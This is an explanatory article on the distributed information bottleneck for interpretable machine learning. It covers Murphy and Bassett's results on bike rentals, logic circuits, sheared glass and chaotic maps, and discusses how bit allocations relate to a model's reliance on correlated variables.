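The coefficient is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distinguishability score that runs from 0, for values the prediction network cannot distinguish, to 1, for values it can distinguish perfectly. Murphy and Bassett draw cells with a score of 0 in white and cells with a score of 1 in dark blue.

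For two Gaussian clouds with the same spread and centres d standard deviations apart, the coefficient is exp(−d²/8). The distinguishability is 0.39 at d = 2 and 0.86 at d = 4. These scores are lower than the success rates of an observer guessing which of two equally likely values produced a code, who would be right about 84% of the time at d = 2 and 98% at d = 4. A pale blue cell can therefore mark a difference that the prediction network can use quite well.

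The matrix avoids one weakness of the KL divergence because it compares the clouds with one another instead of with the reference distribution. The distinguishability of heads and tails is 0.88 for the version of the coin code with a KL divergence of 1.20 bits, and almost exactly 1 for the version with 2.83 bits.

The same number of bits can give very different matrices. Take a variable with four equally likely values, a, b, c and d, and three codes that each carry exactly 1 bit about it:

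- A hard grouping sends one symbol for a or b and another for c or d.
- A soft grouping arranges the values in a ring and uses four symbols. Value a sends symbol 1 or 2 at random, b sends 2 or 3, c sends 3 or 4, and d sends 4 or 1.
- An unreliable report sends the exact value half the time and a blank otherwise.

| Distinguishability | a and b | a and c | a and d | b and c | b and d | c and d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
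| Hard grouping | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft grouping | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Unreliable report | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The hard grouping is the answer to one yes-or-no question, which is how most people picture a bit, but the soft grouping doesn't correspond to any such question. Neighbouring values share a symbol half the time, and values on opposite sides of the ring never do. Murphy and Bassett point out that a decision tree cannot represent a soft grouping, so the matrix itself has to describe it. They found a soft grouping for the day of the week in the bike-rental data. It distinguished the weekend from the working week most clearly, but it also partly distinguished other pairs of days.

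The bit count depends on how often each value occurs, which the matrix doesn't show. A code that only separates a value with probability 1 in 1,000 from all the others carries about 0.01 bits, but the matrix still shows a complete row of dark blue cells for that value. A variable with a tiny allocation can therefore have a striking matrix, and separating the rare value from the others may matter greatly when it occurs.

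### Bike rentals at 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits

Bikeshare is a standard dataset for testing interpretable models. It records hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C. in 2011 and 2012, and the task is to predict each hour's rentals from 12 variables that describe the date, time and weather. Murphy and Bassett show the matrices for four of the most informative variables at four points in the run. The totals are summed KL costs, so "2 bits" means at most 2 bits.

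- **2 bits.** Most of the information is about the hour, which the code divides into commuting times, the middle of the night and everything else. A little goes to the apparent temperature, enough to separate hot from cold. The model uses nothing about the season or about whether it is a working day.
- **4 bits.** The code for the hour now separates the morning commute from the evening one. The model also starts to use the working-day variable.
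- **8 and 16 bits.** The model uses nearly all the information in the hour and finer differences in apparent temperature. The code for the season separates winter from the warmer seasons.

With 24 equally common values, the hour has an entropy of log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Once the model uses nearly all of that information, the hour probably accounts for more than half of the 8-bit total.

At 4 bits the model already predicts about as well as additive models, which receive all 12 variables at full precision but cannot let one variable change the effect of another. This is probably because the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. An additive model can raise its prediction at commuting times, but it has to raise it by the same amount on a Sunday. The 4-bit model receives only a crude version of each variable, but it can combine them freely.

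The 2024 tutorial reruns the analysis, again with all 12 variables. As before, the most useful bit is about the hour and roughly separates night, commuting times and the rest. At 4 bits, the model also uses the year, whether it is a working day, and a rough split between temperatures above and below about 15°C. As the total rises, the year and the working day each contribute part of a bit early on and then level off, while temperature takes a growing share. With 7 bits, the model predicts better than additive models.

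The two runs differ in one respect, the temperature variable the model relied on. In the earlier run, apparent temperature was among the first variables the model used. In the later one, the model relied on measured temperature and took almost nothing from apparent temperature, presumably because the two columns record nearly the same thing, as Murphy and Bassett suggest. Neither plot therefore shows whether cyclists respond to how warm it feels or to the measured temperature, but in both runs some measure of warmth is useful.

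In his 2025 post, Murphy reduces the data to four variables: hour, season, year and day of the week. The best model then needs about 10 bits. At that point, the remaining white cells are easier to interpret than the many blue ones. They show that the model still cannot tell apart spring and autumn, the hours between 2 a.m. and 6 a.m., or Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday.

### Ranking whole variables with LassoNet

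A simpler way to find which variables matter is to remove them one after another and watch the error. *LassoNet* (2019) does this while training a neural network. Each variable connects directly to the output and also to the hidden units, but it can use the hidden units only while its direct connection is active. A penalty on each variable pushes these connections to exactly zero. As the penalty grows, variables drop out, which gives the order in which they were removed and the error for each number of remaining variables.

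Murphy and Bassett ran the distributed bottleneck and LassoNet on the same data. On Bikeshare, the distributed bottleneck reached most of its final accuracy with a few bits, mainly from the hour. LassoNet's error fell substantially only after it had included several whole variables. LassoNet can include or exclude the hour, but it cannot include only the distinction between night and day.

The results were less compact on two other datasets, where the distributed bottleneck needed information from many variables at once. MiceProtein contains the levels of 77 proteins in mice, and the model sorts the mice into eight categories related to Down syndrome. MIMIC-II contains 17 measurements of intensive-care patients, and the model predicts whether they will die in hospital. On both datasets, the information from some variables soon levelled off, while other variables kept contributing more as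 the total information rose. An ordering of whole variables cannot show these different rates.

The two error curves should not be compared point by point, since one counts bits and the other counts columns. Which count is more useful depends on the purpose. The distributed bottleneck describes what a model uses in finer detail. But a hospital that wants to order fewer laboratory tests needs to know which measurements it can drop, and a model that takes a tenth of a bit from each of 17 measurements still requires all 17. LassoNet addresses that problem directly.

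### Effect curves and accuracy

Additive models show the direction and size of each variable's effect, which neither of these methods does. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, train one small network for each input variable and add up the outputs. An analyst can see a variable's effect by plotting its network's output against it. The models performed about as well as the best existing additive models and better than logistic regression or shallow decision trees. However, they can't represent one variable changing the effect of another.

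The effect curves for the hour of the day supported the groups in the distinguishability matrix. Night, commuting times and the remaining hours had clearly different effects on rentals. The curves for temperature and apparent temperature, however, contradicted each other, and Murphy and Bassett suspect interactions between variables that the additive model could not represent. The same two variables traded places between the two bottleneck runs. An effect curve is easy to read but may not make sense on its own.

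Murphy and Bassett also compared the methods' accuracy. NODE, a network built from an ensemble of decision trees, allows any interaction between variables. NODE-GAM is its additive version, and NODE-GA²M also allows interactions between pairs of variables. The scores are root mean squared errors for Bikeshare and the wine ratings. For the two intensive-care datasets, they are the percentage of the time that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing would score 50.

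| Method | Bikeshare (lower is better) | Wine (lower is better) | MIMIC-II (higher is better) | MIMIC-III (higher is better) | Microsoft web search, mean squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | 99.9 | 0.71 | 83.0 | 81.7 | 0.5908 |
| NODE-GAM | 100.7 | 0.71 | 83.2 | 81.4 | 0.5821 |
| NODE-GA²M | 49.8 | 0.67 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 0.5618 |
| LassoNet | 46.0 | 0.68 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 0.5667 |
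| NODE | 36.2 | 0.64 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 0.5570 |
| Distributed bottleneck | 38.0 | 0.62 | 84.9 | 80.2 | 0.5790 |

Allowing interactions helps most on Bikeshare, where the additive models are off by about 100 bikes an hour and letting pairs of variables interact halves the error. The distributed bottleneck (38.0 ± 1.1) comes close to NODE (36.2 ± 1.9), and their reported spreads overlap. The distributed bottleneck has the best average score on the wine and MIMIC-II data, although its lead on MIMIC-II is well within the spread.

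The distributed bottleneck is less competitive on the other two datasets. On MIMIC-III, it scores 80.2 against NODE's 82.8, and even the additive models do better. On the Microsoft data, it beats the additive models but trails NODE, LassoNet and the model with pairwise interactions. Murphy and Bassett call these results "middling" and note that with β near zero the method could in principle match any black-box model, since it places no restriction on the networks. The shortfall may therefore come from the particular networks or their tuning. Even so, an analyst has to explain a model that has actually been trained, and other models were more accurate on both datasets.

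The accuracy scores also come from different models than the simplest explanations do. On Bikeshare, the accurate model has an error of 38.0, while the 4-bit model has an error close to 100. The crude grouping of hours at 4 bits summarizes the 4-bit model well, but it is only a starting point for understanding the accurate one.

### Distinctions without effects

Murphy and Bassett warn that the matrices are easy to over-interpret. A matrix shows which values the prediction network can tell apart, but not how the network uses the difference. For example, the matrix for the hour at 2 bits separates commuting times from the night, but it would look the same whether the model predicted more or fewer rentals at commuting times. Most readers will assume the model predicts more because of what they know about cities.

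Interactions between variables make this harder. At 4 bits the model can tell working days from other days and the morning commute from the evening one. It might use the working-day distinction to change its prediction only at commuting times, or to shift the prediction for the whole day. The matrices could be the same in either case, because the model combines the codes only in the prediction network, which the method leaves as a black box.

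White cells support firmer conclusions than blue ones. If two values have identical clouds, nothing later in the network can respond to the difference between them. A blue cell only means that the network could respond. Training under the penalty tends to remove distinctions that don't help the prediction, so a blue cell that remains under strong compression is probably in use, but the matrix alone cannot prove it.

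Murphy and Bassett also say that people tend to picture each bit as a yes-or-no question and so read soft groupings as hard ones. They recommend using the method alongside others, for example by fitting a model with readable effects to the smaller set of variables that the bottleneck selects. On Bikeshare, an additive model would show whether rentals rise at commuting times, but it would average working days and weekends together. To see how time of day and type of day combine, the analyst would need a model with at least pairwise interactions.

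## Results on logic circuits and simulated glass

The allocations on Bikeshare can look sensible, but nobody can check whether they are right, because nobody knows which distinctions about the hour or the weather a bike-rental model should use. In their 2024 paper, Murphy and Bassett studied two systems that allow a stricter check, a logic circuit small enough to list every possible input and a simulated glass, a material that physicists had already studied with other methods.

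### A circuit with ten inputs

The circuit takes ten inputs, each 0 or 1, and combines them through AND, OR and XOR (exclusive-or) gates into one output bit. Murphy and Bassett generated the wiring at random and trained the network only on input-output pairs. The inputs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a truth table with 1,024 rows describes the circuit completely. All rows are equally likely, so the inputs are independent fair bits. Their codes therefore share no information, and the total bit count doesn't count any information twice.

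Each very small encoder places its codes for 0 and 1 on opposite sides of zero and learns how far apart to put them and how much noise to add. Because a binary input offers only one distinction, the number of bits fully describes the code without a distinguishability matrix.

As the total number of bits grows, the model first uses information from X_3, then from X_10, and then from the other inputs, until it uses all ten bits and predicts the output perfectly. X_3 passes through fewer gates than any other input on its way to the output, so it makes sense that it comes first.

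The number of gates is only a rough guide, though. In their 2022 preprint on complex systems, Murphy and Bassett traced X_6, X_8, X_9 and X_10 to the same XOR gate late in the circuit. One input to an XOR gate is normally useless without the other, but X_10 was informative by itself because the gate's other input is 1 more often than 0. If that input were 1 three-quarters of the time, for example, guessing that the gate outputs the opposite of X_10 would be right three-quarters of the time, so X_10 alone would provide about 0.19 bits of information about the gate's output. The model learned this bias from the data alone.

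X_1 and X_2 have identical roles in the circuit, as do X_4 and X_5, and X_8 and X_9. The encoders compressed the two inputs in each pair almost identically. This is reassuring, because a large difference within a pair could only have come from chance during training.

The most demanding check uses every subset of the ten inputs, from single inputs and the 45 pairs up to the full set. The truth table gives the exact information that each subset provides about the output. A subset of k inputs contains k bits, so it can go on the same plot as the trained models. The curve from the training run stayed close to the upper edge of these points. For a given number of input bits, the models therefore captured about as much information about the output as the best subset, and they came from one half-hour run instead of an exhaustive search.

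Comparing the allocation with the circuit shows that the method finds the structure in the data, at least when the inputs are independent and the truth table is complete. The truth table isn't enough to determine how the trained network works internally.

### "Every" subset in 2022, "a majority" in 2024

According to the 2022 preprint, every subset that the run used was the most informative of its size, but the 2024 paper says only that the run identified "a majority of the most informative subsets". The weaker wording was already in the first version of the 2024 paper, *Information decomposition to identify relevant variation in complex systems with machine learning* (Murphy and Bassett, 2023), published in July 2023.

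The 2022 and 2024 claims can both be true of the same run, although the later one looks like a retreat. Every subset the run visited could be the best of its size, as claimed in 2022, even if the run visited only most of the best subsets, as claimed in 2024.

In the 2022 results, the run started with all ten inputs and then dropped X_4 and X_5 together, so it never settled on a set of nine. Because these two inputs have the same role and nearly the same allocation, a run will tend to skip any subset that contains only one of them. Treating equivalent inputs evenly is a good sign, but it probably makes it harder for a run to visit the best subset of every size.

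The experiments also changed between the papers, although the circuit appears to be the same. In 2022, Murphy and Bassett counted an input as used when its KL cost was above a threshold, and they raised β from 0.0001 to 0.3 over 200,000 steps. In 2024, they counted an input as used when the tighter estimate of its information reached 0.1 bits, raised β from 0.0005 to 5 over 50,000 steps, and used a different prediction network. They don't explain the new wording or repeat in 2024 the claim that every visited subset was the best of its size, so it's not clear whether that still held.

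Under the 0.1-bit threshold, an input counts as included even if the model uses only a tenth of a bit from it, while the exact calculation for the subset assumes that the whole bit is available. The open circles on the plot therefore show that the run selected the right inputs, but not that the model at that point was using each of them in full.

### Six smaller circuits

The supplement to the 2024 paper repeats the analysis on six random circuits with three to six inputs and compares the allocations with two common measures of importance.

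Logistic regression converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. It has trouble with XOR gates, where the effect of one input reverses when the other changes. On four of the six circuits it captured less than 0.2 bits about the output. It did best on a circuit with only one XOR among its four gates, capturing 0.75 bits and predicting 94% of outputs correctly. In four of the circuits the weights still identified one or more of the most informative inputs, so a model that predicts poorly can give a partly correct ranking.

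Here, an input's Shapley value is the information it adds about the output, averaged over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. The values for all the inputs add up to the output's entropy. Murphy and Bassett calculated them from the full truth table, so they had no training error. In all six circuits, the inputs entered the distributed bottleneck's allocation in the same order as their Shapley ranking. The bottleneck therefore adds nothing to Shapley values if the only goal is to rank the inputs of a circuit this small.

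The difference arises because a single number per input doesn't show how much that input reveals by itself. One of the circuits is the XOR of three inputs. Only the last input to be revealed adds any information, and each input comes last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3 bit. In a majority vote of three fair bits, which is not one of the six circuits, each input also has a Shapley value of 1/3 bit, by symmetry. But any one vote agrees with the majority three-quarters of the time and so gives about 0.19 bits by itself, whereas one input to the XOR circuit gives nothing. The distributed bottleneck's plot would distinguish the two circuits, because prediction improves from the first bit of information for the majority vote but hardly improves at first for XOR.

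The shapes of the allocation curves give similar clues. In another three-input circuit, the curve for X_3 rises quickly and then flattens, while the curves for X_1 and X_2 start slowly, steepen and mirror each other. X_3 is useful alone, and the other two are useful mainly in combination. The same shapes appeared in a larger circuit that contained the same arrangement of an AND gate and an XOR gate. Murphy and Bassett could recognise the arrangement because they had the circuit diagrams. These examples don't test the harder task of working out an unknown circuit from its curves.

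The three-way XOR also shows an advantage of partial information. Revealing any two inputs in full takes 2 bits and gives no information about the output. If each encoder instead transmits its bit with about a 6% chance of error, the total is still 2 bits, but the codes together give about 0.36 bits about the output. The trained models followed a smooth curve of this kind. Not every point on that curve is a stable solution. By the same reasoning as for two fair bits, the exact loss is always lowest when either everything or nothing is revealed, so the points in between probably come from models that were still losing information as β rose.

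For a single XOR gate, Murphy and Bassett compared the trained models with 2,500 randomly chosen pairs of separate encoders. The trained models closely followed the upper edge of what those encoders could achieve, so training came close to finding the best codes for this gate, though it isn't guaranteed to do so in general.

### Predicting where a glass will give way

A glass is a solid whose particles are packed without a regular pattern. Shearing a glass means pushing its top sideways relative to its bottom. The glass then deforms intermittently, as small regions suddenly rearrange. Physicists want to know which features of the particles' arrangement predict where the next rearrangement will start.

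Murphy and Bassett used existing two-dimensional simulations of 10,000 particles of two sizes. Some of the glasses had cooled gradually and others rapidly, and rapid cooling leaves a glass less orderly. The gradually cooled glasses had 7,255 rearrangements and the rapidly cooled ones had 10,178. In the simulation data, the origin of each rearrangement is the particle that moves most in the pattern of motion the glass has just stopped resisting. For each origin that was a small particle, Murphy and Bassett picked another small particle at random from the same moment. The network had to distinguish the neighbourhoods of the origins from those of the randomly picked particles, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

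The input variables were 100 densities, measured in 50 rings of increasing radius around the central particle. Each ring had one density for the small particles and another for the large particles. Each density had its own encoder.

With a total of 1 bit from all 100 densities, the model was right 71.8% of the time for the gradually cooled glass and 69.5% for the rapidly cooled glass. With 20 bits, accuracy rose to 91.3% and 85.4%. Beyond 20 bits, its accuracy was comparable to that of a support vector machine, a classifier that adds up all 100 densities with learned weights and compares the sum with a cutoff. The bottleneck model reached similar accuracy with an average of a fifth of a bit from each density, while the support vector machine receives every density at full precision.

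The total is still far above the one bit of a yes-or-no answer, because separate encoders cannot add up the densities before compressing them.

The 71.8% accuracy at 1 bit describes the model that training found and shouldn't be taken as a limit set by the glass. In the 2022 preprint, Murphy and Bassett report a model for the gradually cooled glass that was right almost 85% of the time using only one density, that of the large particles in a ring near the centre. A yes-or-no prediction from one density sorts its values into two groups, and recording the group takes at most 1 bit. So an encoder with a 1-bit code should be able to reach about the same accuracy, unless traces of other densities or differences between the two samples account for the gap. Training rewards predictive information rather than the percentage of correct answers, which may partly explain the gap.

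The earlier run also shows that more bits are not always better. With the bottlenecks almost fully open, the network fitted its training examples nearly perfectly but did much worse on examples it had not seen. Raising β closed most of this gap, because the penalty on information then outweighed the benefit of keeping details peculiar to the training examples. The model could then drop most of the 100 densities and lose only a few percentage points of accuracy.

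### Which radii received the bits

In a glass, particles tend to sit at certain distances from each other, so the average density around a particle has peaks and troughs. The first bits of information came from the troughs nearest the centre, for both particle sizes and both cooling methods. A particle in a trough is somewhere that normal packing would leave mostly empty, so its presence plausibly marks a weak spot. Most of the information lay close to the centre, as physicists would expect, since rearrangements are local.

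Farther out, extra bits tended to go to the peaks for small particles and the troughs for large ones. In the gradually cooled glass this pattern extended to larger radii, which fits its more regular structure.

For the gradually cooled glass, the most predictive bit was made up of fractions of a bit, mostly from the innermost trough for each particle size. The distinguishability matrices show that the encoders for these two troughs had each learned a threshold. The prediction network couldn't distinguish two densities on the same side of the cutoff, but could partly distinguish a low density from a high one. The cutoffs fell where they best separated neighbourhoods about to rearrange from the others.

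With 20 bits, a few codes became more detailed. In the model of the rapidly cooled glass, only two densities supplied more than 1 bit each. One was the density of small particles in their innermost peak. Its encoder used several soft thresholds, which roughly correspond to having zero, one, two and so on of these particles in the ring.

A glass has no truth table, so the main check is agreement with other methods. The support vector machine's weights and estimated Shapley values for an ordinary neural network broadly agreed with the allocation about which rings mattered most. Earlier work by Schoenholz and colleagues had found the peaks most informative, and the 2022 preprint contrasts its emphasis on troughs with that result. The difference may have more to do with the glasses than with the method, since a support vector machine trained on the preprint's glasses largely agreed with the bottleneck.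 Schoenholz and colleagues had to train millions of support vector machines on different subsets of densities to find the best subsets. One bottleneck run takes several hours on one graphics card and gives a series of subsets, but nobody has checked them against an exhaustive search, which was possible for the circuit.

### Particle positions instead of densities

A simple weighted sum of the densities already predicts rearrangements well, so Murphy and Bassett tried a more basic description, the positions and sizes of the 50 particles nearest the centre. Particles have no natural order and can be anywhere, so they can't each have their own encoder. Instead, a shared encoder compressed each particle using only its position and size. A transformer, a network that can relate any item in a set to any other, then combined the 50 codes.

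In a model that used 66 bits in total for the rapidly cooled glass, or about 1.3 bits per particle, the particles in the troughs near the centre again received the most bits. The codes distinguished different distances and carried almost nothing about direction, so they divided the area around the centre into rings. The model's design did not require this, because the encoder received both distance and direction as ready-made inputs and could have used either as easily. Direction could also have mattered, since shearing pushes the glass in a particular direction.

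This is probably the best evidence from the glass study. The method picked out the same places using two descriptions of the same neighbourhoods, even though the prediction networks were very different. As with the *Mona Lisa*, how the input is split affects what an allocation can show, but here the conclusion stayed the same when the split changed.

### One-bit measurements of chaotic systems

Chaotic systems offer another case with a known answer. One such system repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part. Recording only whether the number is above one half at each step gives one more binary digit of the starting number. A long enough series of these 1-bit records therefore determines the starting number to any desired precision, so finer measurements at each step are unnecessary. A chaotic system's metric entropy is the amount of new information it produces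 per step, which is 1 bit in this example. A perfect measurement captures all of that information in as few bits as possible.

Murphy and Bassett (2023), in *Machine-learning optimized measurements of chaotic dynamical systems via the information bottleneck*, trained encoders to find such measurements. The inputs were successive states of the system, all compressed by the same encoder, and the output was one chosen state from the sequence. This time they opened the bottleneck gradually, stopped once it carried more than 1 bit, and then turned each soft code into a choice between two symbols.

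The experiments used the logistic, Hénon and Ikeda maps, three well-studied systems whose metric entropies are known. With sequences of about ten states, the two-symbol measurements consistently captured at least 99% of the metric entropy. Across 20 training runs per sequence length, the results varied little once the sequences were long enough. For the logistic and Hénon maps, the learned division of the states was a slight variation on one mathematicians had already found.

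For the Ikeda map, the best division looked different from the known ones. It could still be correct, because a chaotic system has many equally good divisions. For example, moving every point one step forward while keeping its symbol gives another one. Training produced different versions when the network had to predict a different state or when the bottleneck opened at a different speed, so a learned code can be close to perfect and still be only one of several.

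Murphy and Bassett limited this study to simple, well-characterised maps. A 2022 workshop paper from the same group, *Characterizing information loss in a chaotic double pendulum with the Information Bottleneck*, gave each state variable of a double pendulum its own bottleneck. It reports the usual trade-off, in which the allocation of information shows which variables matter for predicting the motion, but the measurements are less efficient than those of a single bottleneck.

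All of these results come from one research group, and independent replications are hard to find. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (2026) uses a related method on experimental data, but it compresses a system's past and future each as a whole, so it doesn't divide the bits among input variables. The circuit and glass results should be easy to replicate, because the code and the glass data are public and each analysis in the 2024 paper has a notebook that reruns it from scratch.

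## What an allocation says about reliance

Unlike the logic circuit, most models come without a truth table to check an allocation against. Suppose a bottlenecked credit model takes 0.8 bits from the income column. A reader might conclude any of the following:

- Income carries information about who repays a loan.
- This bottlenecked model uses information from the income column.
- The credit model that the bank already runs relies on income.

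The allocation directly supports the claim that the bottlenecked model can use at most 0.8 bits from the income column, because its decoder receives information about that column only through one code. If the code carried zero bits, changing only someone's recorded income would not affect the prediction.

The allocation is weaker evidence about the data, such as whether income carries information about repayment. If the model predicts well for people outside its training data, its codes jointly hold information about repayment, but a column can receive bits without being informative by itself. For example, each input to an exclusive-or gets a full bit, although neither input alone carries any information about the output. Murphy and Bassett note in their 2024 paper that the allocation does not rank variables by how much information each one carries separately, which would be easy to calculate.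 Some bits may also only help the network memorise its training examples, as happened with the simulated glass when the bottlenecks were almost open.

A column with no bits is even easier to misread, as a very small example shows.

### Two copies of one bit

Let Y be a fair bit, and let X_1 and X_2 be copies of it. A database could contain such a pair of columns if two departments recorded the same fact. Either column alone determines Y.

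The bits that the two encoders pay for equal the bits they jointly carry plus the overlap between their codes. The whole input here is just the bit Y, so

I(U_1;X_1) + I(U_2;X_2) = I(U;Y) + I(U_1;U_2)

Substituting this into the distributed loss gives

L = −(1 − β) I(U;Y) + β I(U_1;U_2)

The codes can carry at most 1 bit about Y, and their overlap cannot be negative. For any β between 0 and 1, the lowest possible loss is therefore β − 1, which the codes reach only when they carry the full bit about Y and have no overlap.

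Two codes that both reveal something about the same fair bit always overlap. Write p(u_1|0) and p(u_1|1) for the probabilities of a code value when the bit is 0 and when it is 1. The codes are independent only if

p(u_1,u_2) − p(u_1)p(u_2) = ¼ [p(u_1|0) − p(u_1|1)] [p(u_2|0) − p(u_2|1)]

is zero for every pair of code values, which requires one of the codes to ignore the bit. The best solution therefore takes 1 bit from one copy and none from the other. The loss treats the copies identically, so which one it takes is arbitrary.

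Splitting the information between the two copies gives a higher loss than using one. Suppose each encoder sends its bit with some probability and a blank otherwise. At β = 0.3, the best equal split sends each copy 70% of the time. The encoders then transmit 1.4 bits in total and provide 0.91 bits about Y, for a loss of −0.49, compared with −0.70 for using one copy. The equal split is also unstable. With probabilities p_1 and p_2, the loss is −(1 − β)(p_1 + p_2) + p_1p_2, so raising one probability by a small amount d and lowering the other by d reduces the loss by d². A chance difference in the starting weights can therefore decide which column gets the whole allocation.

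The KL penalty used in training also favors one code over two. The smallest possible penalty for a Gaussian code of a fair bit with signal-to-noise ratio r is ½ ln(1 + r) nats. When two codes carry the same bit, the decoder's information about it depends only on the sum of their ratios, and the penalty is smaller if one code has the whole sum than if two codes divide it.

A variable can be relevant even if its allocation is zero bits. If the model takes its bit from X_2, then X_1 has an allocation of zero even though it determines the outcome and matches every prediction. The allocation counts the bits the model takes from a column, which can differ from the bits the codes reveal about that column. For the same reason, a credit model that takes nothing from a column for race can still make predictions that depend strongly on race if postcodes reveal it.

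The circuit's matching inputs behaved differently from copies because they were independent bits that played the same role. Each supplied information that the other lacked, so the model used both about equally. When two inputs are copies, either can replace the other, so a penalty on every bit of information favours using only one.

That preference comes from how the loss penalises bits. *Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (2025) describes a related case within a single code, where encodings that are equally good overall can spread their information differently among the components. A penalty proportional to the sum of the components' bits favours the encoding without overlap, while a nonlinear penalty may favour an overlapping one. Changing the penalty might therefore change how correlated columns share bits, even if the data stay the same.

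### Partly overlapping variables

Columns in real data usually overlap only partly. Suppose X_1 still equals Y, but X_2 agrees with Y only 90% of the time. X_2 then carries 0.53 bits of information about Y, but adds nothing once X_1 is known. For every β between 0 and 1, the best solution takes the whole bit from X_1. The choice is no longer arbitrary, but X_2 still gets nothing, even though it is quite informative about Y.

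Now let both columns agree with Y 90% of the time, with independent errors. One column alone gives 0.53 bits about Y, and the two together give 0.74. If each encoder must send its bit either in full or not at all, the best choice depends on the bottleneck strength:

| β | Bits from X_1 and X_2 | Information about Y |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.21 | 1 and 1 | 0.74 bits |
| 0.21 to 0.53 | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 0.53 bits |
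| Above 0.53 | 0 and 0 | 0 bits |

Encoders that can send part of a bit would make these changes more gradual. An allocation of zero still needs to be reported with the β or total number of bits used, because the column that gets nothing at β = 0.4 supplies a full bit at β = 0.1, where the small correction it offers outweighs the penalty for sending that bit.

In the middle row, the allocation can also change between training runs. This may have happened in the two Bikeshare analyses, since one favoured apparent temperature and the other favoured measured temperature, though their training set-ups also differed. To check for this, an analyst can retrain from several random starts and look for columns that gain bits when others lose them.

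Applying different penalties to different columns is a more direct test. If X_1 and X_2 are exact copies with β = 0.3, raising the penalty on X_1 alone to 0.31 makes X_2 the only optimal choice, with no loss of accuracy. If a small increase in one column's penalty moves the bits to another column and the error stays the same, the columns are probably substitutes.

### Equally accurate models

Other models may rely on different columns for the same reason. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures this with two quantities. The first, model reliance, applies to one trained model and is its expected loss after scrambling a variable across the rows of the data, divided by its expected loss before. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means scrambling doubles the loss.

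Model class reliance is the range of reliance on an input, from lowest to highest, across a set of models. To define the set, Fisher and colleagues choose a class of models and a reference model, then include every model in the class whose loss is at most ε above the reference's. They call this the Rashomon set.

In the duplicate example, a model that reads only X_1 is wrong half the time after X_1 is scrambled, while a model that reads only X_2 is unaffected. Reliance on X_1 among accurate models therefore ranges from none to complete. An accurate bottlenecked model with zero bits for X_1 establishes only the low end of this range, by showing that accurate prediction is possible without reading X_1. It doesn't limit how heavily another accurate model might rely on X_1.

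Repeated bottleneck runs can find more of the range but may miss its ends. Fisher and colleagues worked out how to calculate or bound the range for linear models and some kernel models, and left the problem open for neural networks. The bottleneck penalty also favours models that use less information in every run, and the bank's model may not have been under any pressure to do so.

Scrambling correlated variables can create impossible cases, such as a six-year-old with a pension. Fisher and colleagues therefore also define conditional reliance, which is measured by scrambling a variable only among rows that match on the others. For example, to see what wealth adds to age in predicting promotion, wealth is swapped only among people of the same age. If two variables are exact copies, rows that match on one also match on the other, so the swap changes nothing, even in a model that uses only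 X_1. Conditional reliance measures dependence on information that the other variables don't contain, and it is harder to estimate because close matches can be rare.

### True to the model or true to the data

Assigning zero to a duplicate column is wrong for some purposes and correct for others. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make this argument about Shapley values for a model's individual predictions in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the model's expected prediction when that input becomes known, so it depends on how the calculation treats inputs that are still unknown. The interventional version varies the unknown inputs independently of the known ones, while the observational version keeps the correlations in the data.

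Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Interventional values give body mass index no credit because the model doesn't use it, while observational values give it credit because it is correlated with inputs the model does use.

The interventional and observational versions each did better in one of two practical tests. In the first, simulated loan applicants changed their features to the average value one at a time, starting with the highest ranked. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster, since changing a feature that the model does not use leaves the prediction the same. In the second, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, and the aim was to find those genes. The observational ranking identified more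 of them, because it also gave credit to genes that the model did not use but that were correlated with genes it did use.

The gene model was a Lasso, a linear model whose penalty tends to keep only a few variables from each correlated group. Chen and colleagues also tried an Elastic Net, whose penalty lets correlated variables share the weight, and the interventional values also spread the credit across those variables.

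An allocation resembles an interventional attribution for a Lasso model. It gives no bits to a column that the model doesn't read, and training tends to choose among columns that can substitute for each other. This suits someone who wants to know what the bottlenecked model responds to. But a gene with zero bits may be able to replace a chosen one, so a biologist deciding which genes to test next would need to check for this before discarding it. The same difficulty arises outside bottleneck methods, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes it as fundamental to judging the importance of correlated features.

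### Training on another model's outputs

To study the bank's existing model, an analyst could train the bottlenecked model to predict the existing model's outputs instead of actual repayments. The allocation would then show what information about the columns is enough to reproduce those outputs. This comes closer to showing which columns the bank's model relies on, but the bottlenecked model can match the outputs while using different columns.

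Suppose the bank's model reads only X_2, and X_1 is an exact copy of it. The imitator can take its whole bit from X_1 and none from X_2, and still match every output in the data. The allocation would then assign the bit to a column the bank's model doesn't read. The two models would give different outputs only on a row where X_1 and X_2 differ, and no such row exists.

Fisher and colleagues could not inspect COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, so they trained kernel models to predict its violent-crime scores, using records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among the models that predicted the scores accurately, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. Reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61.

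Fisher and colleagues state that extending these ranges to COMPAS requires assuming that at least one accurate imitator relies on each group of variables as much as COMPAS relies on that group or on unmeasured stand-ins for it. The scores alone cannot confirm this. COMPAS does not use race explicitly, so even a large reliance on race in an imitator would not show that COMPAS takes race as an input. The imitator might be using race in place of an input the researchers did not have.

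A single bottleneck run would support weaker conclusions about reliance, because it gives one imitator instead of a range of them. The conclusions are stronger if the inputs vary independently and the imitator matches the original model on every possible combination. If a column then gets an allocation of zero, the imitator's output does not change with that column, so the original's output cannot either. If the match is only close, the imitator may have dropped a column that the original uses in rare cases.

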